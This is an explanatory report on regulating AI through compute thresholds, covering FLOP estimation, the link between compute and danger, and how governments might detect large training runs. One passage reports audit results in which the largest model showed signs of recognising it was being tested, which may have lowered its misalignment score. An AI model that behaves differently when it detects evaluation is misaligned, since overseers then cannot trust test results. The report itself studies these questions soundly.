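# Governing only the largest AI training runs, and what that leaves out

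## What does it mean to govern only the largest training runs?

One way to regulate artificial intelligence is to concentrate on the few very large computations that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use to produce their most capable models, and to leave nearly everyone else who builds AI alone. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. Such laws set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer takes on legal duties. The developer may have to tell the government about the model, test it for dangerous abilities, or guard it against theft.

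### Training runs and their size

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions, repeating this process trillions of times.

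The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. Chip makers measure the speed of their hardware in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The largest runs need hundreds of thousands of times that much.

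For language models a short formula gives a good estimate before the run begins:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which sets out this derivation, leaves out a term that depends on how much text the model reads at once, because that term is usually small.

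*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta published.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a "mixture of experts" model, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (DeepSeek-AI, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). The convention is to count only these active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does in its table of open models. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much, and would rank DeepSeek-V3 above the Llama model, even though it took less than a tenth of the Llama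 model's compute.

A regulator also has to define which computations count as part of the run. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, the developer turns that model into a usable product. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this second stage as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. In 2024 post-training took little compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours for it, under 0.2 percent. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining and at most 14 percent, except for one small robotics model. They therefore recommended counting only pretraining,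 although they accepted that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Those proportions don't apply to a developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, and the EU's rule counts both stages. DeepSeek's totals also exclude the research and trial runs that came before the official one.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches any duty to inference compute.

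Meta and DeepSeek both released their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. DeepSeek also used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to pass reasoning skills from its R1 series to DeepSeek-V3. The company reported that DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the other open models of its day, though five months earlier Meta had released a Llama model trained with more than ten times as much compute. This is probably due in part to algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given level of ability with less training compute. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimated that this progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year.

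### What a regulator could cover

Some rules have to cover all AI development, since a model of any size can infringe copyright or expose private data. But a duty to report and test every training run would fall on students and small firms whose models carry almost no risk of large-scale harm, and the government could enforce it only by watching what people do on their own computers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considered hardware surveillance of that kind and called it "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

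A government could instead regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, education or public services. This suits harms that depend on the setting. If an employer's screening software discriminates, the size of the model behind it hardly matters. Rules on use work less well when the danger lies in what a general-purpose model can do for anyone who obtains it. A thief can copy the weights before the model has any approved use. Belfield (2024) also points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

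Governing only the largest training runs means applying rules at the point where the most capable models are created. The idea took its present form in two papers from 2023. In March, Shavit, at Harvard, observed that the largest runs need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which leaves a physical footprint that inspectors could look for. He sketched a monitoring system modelled on nuclear safeguards. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the policy case. Its two dozen contributors came from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, and acknowledged that this definition was too loose to use in law. In an appendix, they proposed a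 simpler test, which was to treat any general model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous.

Almost none of the people who developed the approach wanted it to be used alone. Anderljung and colleagues called it one part of a broader set of policies, and Heim and Koessler argued that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on training compute. "Only" is therefore best read as applying to one class of danger, large-scale harm from general-purpose models. For that class, the proposal is to oversee the largest training runs and exempt the rest.

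### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. The worst dangers from general-purpose AI, such as help with biological weapons, very damaging cyberattacks or systems that evade human control, appear first in the most capable models.
2. Making the most capable models takes the most training compute.
3. A developer can work out a run's training compute before starting it.
4. Only a few organisations can afford that much compute.
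5. So a government that watches those few runs will catch most of the danger, at little cost to anyone else.

The argument requires only that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, not that smaller models will always be harmless. Algorithmic progress will almost certainly bring those abilities to cheaper models later. Scrutiny of the leading models is meant to give society time to respond, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that society could use the interval to understand a new ability and prepare defences before it spreads. The conclusion therefore also depends on the interval being long enough and on someone using it. Otherwise, a government could see every danger when it first appears and still fail to prevent most of the harm.

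The argument is also limited to general-purpose models, though a narrow system can be dangerous even at a tiny scale. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. They left such systems to other, more specific laws.

Advocates of governing only the largest training runs worry most about the assumption that capable models need the most compute. Shavit called it a matter of "uncertainty and ongoing disagreement". Belfield listed developments that would weaken it, including large algorithmic improvements and better ways to spread one run across many sites. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that if millions of people could build a frontier model, it might make more sense to regulate use and defend against misuse.

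Compute is more appealing than direct measures of danger, such as a model's abilities, because it can be calculated before training starts. A developer chooses N and D when it plans the run, and it plans carefully because tens of millions of dollars are at stake. Anderljung and colleagues found no rigorous way to tell beforehand whether a planned model would be dangerous, and a rule meant to apply during training cannot depend on test results that come later.

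Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run would cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore roughly mean covering well-funded start-ups as well as very rich companies. Belfield, also in 2024, thought that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide, each doing a frontier run once or twice a year, and that compliance would add only a small fraction to what they already spend.

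The strategy has two main drawbacks. First, the compute threshold is hard to define and goes out of date, because the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has also projected that a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models. Second, models below the threshold go unmonitored, including small models built for harm and modified copies of large ones.

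### Filter or verdict

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares compute thresholds with capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that calls for extra safety measures once a model has it. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a given level of harm may be. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. People ultimately care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. Abilities are easier to test, and compute is the easiest to measure but the furthest removed from actual harm.

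They conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold leads to closer examination and perhaps some precautions, such as better security for the weights. That examination, based mainly on capability thresholds, then determines whether the developer may go ahead and on what conditions. If the model turns out to be harmless, its developer has had to do some extra paperwork and testing. Environmental regulators in the United States similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment.

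The alternative is to prohibit every run above the threshold, as some proposals for international treaties would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. One would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP, another any run above 10^25, and two any run above 10^27. Three of the four also set a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins. The strictest proposal would have prohibited the training runs for two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The two most permissive would have required licensing or monitoring for the Llama run but not for DeepSeek-V3.

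Heim and Koessler sensibly propose that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and more provisional duties. A prohibition based on compute alone breaks that rule. Defenders of such a prohibition would have to argue that the danger is too great, or the later tests too unreliable, to allow any case-by-case judgement.

Models below the threshold, however, get no further examination under the threshold rules, even when the threshold is meant only as a filter. If one of them is dangerous, no later test will correct the mistake. Missing a dangerous model is therefore usually worse than flagging a safe one, which is a reason to set the threshold low. But each reduction brings in more developers who can less easily afford the tests. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the exemption to be broad and clear, so that small and academic developers would never have to wonder whether the rules applied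 to them.

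## Does training compute pick out the most dangerous models?

Exempting every model below a compute threshold makes sense only if nearly all dangerous models are above it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to expect this. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk. They accept that none of these relationships is perfect. The first is by far the best established.

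### From compute to danger

Researchers call the prediction error "loss". At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's overall loss is the average of these token losses over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be 0.69.

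*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the formula C ≈ 6ND, found that loss falls steadily as training compute grows:

L ≈ (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each further cut of 11 percent takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The relation holds for a fixed training method, and only if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Within those limits, developers can use small runs to forecast the loss of a much larger one. But the scaling laws only describe past results, and Heim and Koessler warn that the pattern may not last, for instance if pretraining comes to matter less for a model's final abilities.

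A regulator cares about what a model can do, and loss predicts that less well. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though further scaling reversed the trend for some of these. Other abilities seem to arrive suddenly, partly because of how tests are scored. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump when the test only scores the whole task. A regulator who measured the steps might anticipate the jump, but Heim and Koessler point out that finding the right thing to measure is hard.

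Risk depends on many things besides a model's ability, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick. In 2024 Heim and Koessler had no data to show whether greater ability reduces risk more than it increases it.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December 2026 post, Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could have lowered its score. If the result holds up, larger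 models may be less likely to act against their developers' intentions, but they would still be more dangerous in the hands of someone planning a cyberattack.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but still think it is the best basis for deciding which models to examine. They list six useful properties of training compute and argue that each of the other measures lacks at least one property that a first filter needs.

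The most important property of training compute is that it tracks risk, though proponents of compute thresholds acknowledge that this is perhaps also the most controversial. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply. It is cheap to measure, and a FLOP count keeps its meaning over time, whereas benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, soon go out of date. Developers know the approximate figure before training, so they can have strong security in place before there are model weights to steal. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check chip use without seeing the model's design or data.

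Training compute is also hard to game. A developer may be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much worse, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model, which is the kind the regulator means to exempt.

Risk estimates and capability tests come too late to serve as a first filter, and so does the number of users, which is unknown until after release. User numbers can still be used to filter products already on the market. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

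Compute is hard to game only while training methods stay the same, and those methods keep changing. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that developers will always look for ways to use less compute because it costs money. Banks generally want to grow even though American banking law sets stricter rules for banks with more capital, whereas AI developers would rather reach the same result with fewer FLOP, and a threshold gives them another reason to try. The essay's example was an openly released model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

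Heim and Koessler regard such improvements as natural progress, not evasion. That fairly describes developers' motives, but the regulator fails to identify the model either way. The historical record supports their position better. The compute used in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010, so developers as a group used the compute they saved for bigger runs. As long as they keep doing so, greater efficiency need not stop the regulator from identifying the leading models.

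### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues at length against thresholds and calls the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score for a model of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. More and more of the larger models scored below the best small one.

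These comparisons are weaker evidence against using compute than they look, because compute depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B had only 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23. Falcon therefore has more than twenty times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. The better model still came from the smaller run, but it was also the newer one. The leaderboard figures compare the best small model with every large one, so they show that a large run can produce a mediocre model, not that the best model on any given day came from a small run.

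Hooker's explanation for these results, that better data and methods can substitute for extra compute, is more troubling for thresholds. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured both effects at small scale. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over those years was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvement in model recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Two developers could therefore report the same FLOP count but have very different models because one had better data.

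That experiment used a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, and the gains may differ in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improved methods help little or even hurt in small runs, and help more as compute grows. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. The larger run starts with 100,000 times as much compute, and once both use the technique, it has about 360,000 times as much effective compute. So better methods can let smaller runs reach a given ability while still keeping the biggest runs ahead.

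Hooker also objects that a FLOP count leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous or safe. Two models may have used the same amount of compute even though only one has had safety training. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private data, but models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP already have these problems. Each language a model covers requires extra compute, so a single threshold may penalise developers who try to serve more people.

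Biological models usually need much less compute. In 2023 a US executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM used six times that much, and Hooker saw no sign that models of this size were clearly riskier than earlier ones. She also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

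Her broadest complaint is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The policies she examined gave no reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number. She warned that a threshold set too high would be "decorative".

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what thresholds are for. A filter only needs to rank models roughly by danger, so that examiners begin with the ones most likely to matter. The examiners can then find out which of two equally large models has had safety training.

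In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, refined this view. They recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advised against using it to track a particular level of ability over time. This answers most of Hooker's objections if compute ranks models in roughly the right order.

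### Abilities that a FLOP count misses

Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation between pretraining compute and ability had weakened. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explained why in a joint 2025 article. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and total training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities. Developers then began to rely on other methods. The writers said lawmakers could have updated the threshold from time to time if pretraining had only become more efficient, but the whole process of making a model was changing, and nobody knew how much each part contributed.

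One difficulty is that some FLOP add far more ability than others. An example is the comparison between two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high. The second had been through reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high scored 77 percent. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1-high scored 95 percent.

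o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Under the 2020 scaling law, 10 percent more pretraining would have lowered the loss by only about half a percent. OpenAI had not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o or said how much compute it used, so the base model and the compute figure are best guesses. o1-high also spends more compute on each answer, so reasoning training doesn't account for its whole gain over GPT-4o.

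DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using reinforcement learning. The model scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, before this training and 71 percent after 8,000 steps of it. The training took about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. Across the industry, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when the article appeared, and the writers expected that reasoning training might soon make up most of the total.

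The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that reasoning training caused it.

Kaplan's published figures allow a more direct check of the ranking. 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149 on Anthropic's own version of the index. All three had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876, which probably took a larger pretraining run, but it scored 137. Anyone who ranked these models by pretraining would have examined GPT-4.5 before o1 and o3, which both scored higher.

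Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their pretraining loss was the same to three decimal places, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is strong evidence against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. Counting post-training compute too would help, but a simple total would still treat a FLOP of reasoning training as equal to a FLOP of pretraining.

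A second difficulty is that developers use compute in ways that may never enter the total, such as distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The usual count for a student model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

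Developers also use existing models to write training data. GPT-4o generated text for training Microsoft's phi-4, using about 25 percent as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, although this has been described as a relatively extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments, including the tasks, tools and marking schemes. Many developers also train separate reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning, which can involve generating millions of responses. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

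Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher, mainly undermines the belief that small training runs are harmless. It is weaker evidence against the belief that new capabilities appear first in the largest runs, because the strong teacher has to be trained before the student. A compute threshold may therefore already have covered the teacher by the time the student appears.

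Models also gain abilities after training. Anthropic's Claude Code connects a Claude model to tools and databases, which makes it a much better programmer without additional training. Hooker gives the example of a user who puts sensitive biological data in a long prompt, which adds nothing to the model's training compute.

A user can also spend more inference compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times as much inference compute might be unable to use most of it, because performance reaches a plateau that takes researchers a long time to overcome. On the ARC Prize reasoning test, however, performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute.

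Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. The expense of inference gives some protection, since users must pay for the extra ability with every answer. Customers can also spend more on inference with the largest models, so extra inference compute doesn't necessarily change which models are most capable.

Despite these criticisms, the writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did not want to abandon compute as a measure. They thought the most advanced abilities would probably continue to appear where developers used the most compute. But they worried that the compute regulators count might account for a shrinking share of what makes a model capable, until it no longer showed even which models were at the frontier.

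### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan, and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, also made it publicly. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of ability.

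Kaplan gave algorithmic progress as the main reason. He thought it had driven so much of the recent growth in ability that total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, and without slowing its research. He still regarded compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI development, since companies need enormous amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that kept every run below 10^26 FLOP would still be very large and rich, but a law based only on the size of each run might not cover its models.

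In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too, and that the models below that threshold were more likely to be earlier versions of Opus.

Nesov also considered the possibility that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He estimated that newer methods had since made pretraining about three times as efficient, so a developer using them would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. These are an outsider's guesses. He had earlier put the first Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the disclosure had just led him to think the true figure might be about a quarter of that. Outside estimates of training compute can be far off, which is a good reason to be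 careful with any chart that plots them against ability.

Anthropic's scores for its own models also roughly track model size, with exceptions. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on the company's index, and Fable 5.1, released in August, scored 174.6. In September Opus 5.5, which belongs to a smaller line of models, overtook both with 177.4. The largest line led again with Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model yet released, which scored 179.4. Without a FLOP count for each model, nobody outside the company can say whether ranking them by training compute would have matched their ranking by score.

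The disclosure also covers only models that Anthropic has released. An internal model from November scored 186.3, well above Fable 5.2, but the statement about 10^26 FLOP doesn't apply to it, so it may have come from a much larger run.

### The largest runs and the safest models

The evidence that the most capable models come from the largest training runs is much stronger than the evidence that every model below a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, is safe.

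The most capable models still seem to come from very large training runs, though not always the largest. The exceptions mostly involve expensive models with similar capabilities, such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, or Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A regulator who examined the 20 models trained with the most compute would very probably have included all four. In these cases, no cheap model from a small developer led the field.

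The claim that every model below a fixed compute threshold is safe is much harder to defend. If frontier models are examined because they may be dangerous, then the 10^26 FLOP threshold in several American laws is already too high, because some of Anthropic's frontier models fell below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would probably bring more of its own models under the rules. A lower threshold would help for a time, but further progress in training methods would make it less effective too, and developers could still use distillation to give a small model some of the abilities of a large one.

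Most laws of this kind depend on both claims, using the ranking to justify examining the largest runs and the number to justify exempting the rest. Erben and colleagues prefer to look for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This approach needs only the ranking, but it gives no assurance that models outside that group are harmless.

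## Can a government find and check the largest training runs?

A compute threshold is only useful if the regulator finds out which runs cross it. Supporters think the main practical advantage of the approach is that a regulator can do this. A very large run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, as much electricity as a small city and often hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt one. Belfield compares AI with nuclear technology, where each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

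### Who has the means

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of a run like this:

Cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800 chip they assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs between $120 million and $560 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much.

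Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for 10^26 FLOP was lower, at about $70 million. Denain and Wu assume low utilisation because the H800 has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and connections. A developer with better chips would therefore pay less. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because it uses the chips less efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest known runs, cost about $490 million.

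The leading companies can easily afford this. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so even a $560 million run would have taken about 6 percent of that. The Chinese company MiniMax, by contrast, spent $141 million on all its research computing in the year to September 2025. That would pay for a few runs of 10^25 FLOP, but barely for the cheapest run of 10^26.

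No company can put its whole budget into one run. Denain and Wu found that the final runs for released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A company that copies methods already proven elsewhere can skip some of this spending, but three companies are too few to estimate how much.

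By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, including Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Aramco as well as the leading American companies. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Both counts must be higher by now. Belfield's figure of five to ten companies therefore seems about right for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but too low for 10^25.

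Chip-making is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that most such companies have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also makes custom chips for the largest cloud and internet companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

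A large part of that capacity is in a fairly small number of places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's public database *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. The share in large data centres is probably higher, because the 44 percent covers only the sites Epoch AI has catalogued so far.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. That supply was equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s, so other users probably had more than 8 million. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 to 87,000 H100s, or at most around 1 percent of that remainder. A regulator can list the companies most likely to attempt a run that size, but it can't assume that nobody else has enough chips.

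### One run, from chips to report

If a developer plans that 90-day run, the first outsiders who could notice are the chip maker, the manufacturer and whoever assembles the servers. They know how many chips they sold and to whom. Large orders stand out because sales are concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five biggest customers account for about half its data-centre revenue. Customs and export officials may also see the shipment. But none of them learns what the buyer will use the chips for, which could just as well be serving chatbot users as training a new model.

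Officials also can't tell from a sale where the chips will be a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume someone can verify the final user and catch diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

The data centre is much easier to detect. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply about 1.26 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would draw roughly 45 to 110 megawatts. Neighbours, the electricity company and local planning officials would know about a building of that size. Epoch AI finds such sites through news reports, satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and can estimate their power and computing capacity. It has done this even for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

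A government can find a large data centre without being able to tell whether a large training run is happening inside. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. The 90-day run would occupy 3 to 6 percent of it. If the company could use the whole site efficiently for a single run, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in two to five days. From outside, either case would look like normal activity at a busy data centre. Power readings don't show whether a training run is under way, because climate simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of electricity, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

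If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows much more. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies as they use banks, to check who customers are, keep records and report certain activity. They considered the scheme highly feasible because cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each customer uses, for how long, how the chips connect to each other and how much power they draw, for billing and fraud detection.

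Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for the provider to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Chip-hours give a firm upper limit on FLOP. With the H800 figures above, a customer who has used fewer than 28 million chip-hours cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP on that provider's machines, unless the run used lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Above that number, the provider can only estimate the run's FLOP, because it doesn't know the customer's utilisation or how much of the time was spent on experiments.

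Providers can also tell training from other work fairly well. Software trained on data about power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The customers in those tests had no reason to mislead anyone, and Ansari found no systematic test involving customers who did.

The bigger weakness is that many developers are their own cloud provider. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips, and SpaceXAI has its own data centres. For those three, the company filing the report would also supply most of the cloud records used to check it. The scheme works better for smaller developers such as MiniMax, which uses only cloud services. A regulator is also least likely to have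 heard from these companies, so their records would still be valuable.

The last step is the developer's report to the regulator. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, how much reinforcement learning followed, and which chip-hours belonged to the final run. Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's test scores, but only roughly. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that it thought used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it couldn't confidently rule out that they used more. A regulator can use such estimates to decide which companies to question, but not to prove that a company has broken the law.

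### Reports, audits and proof

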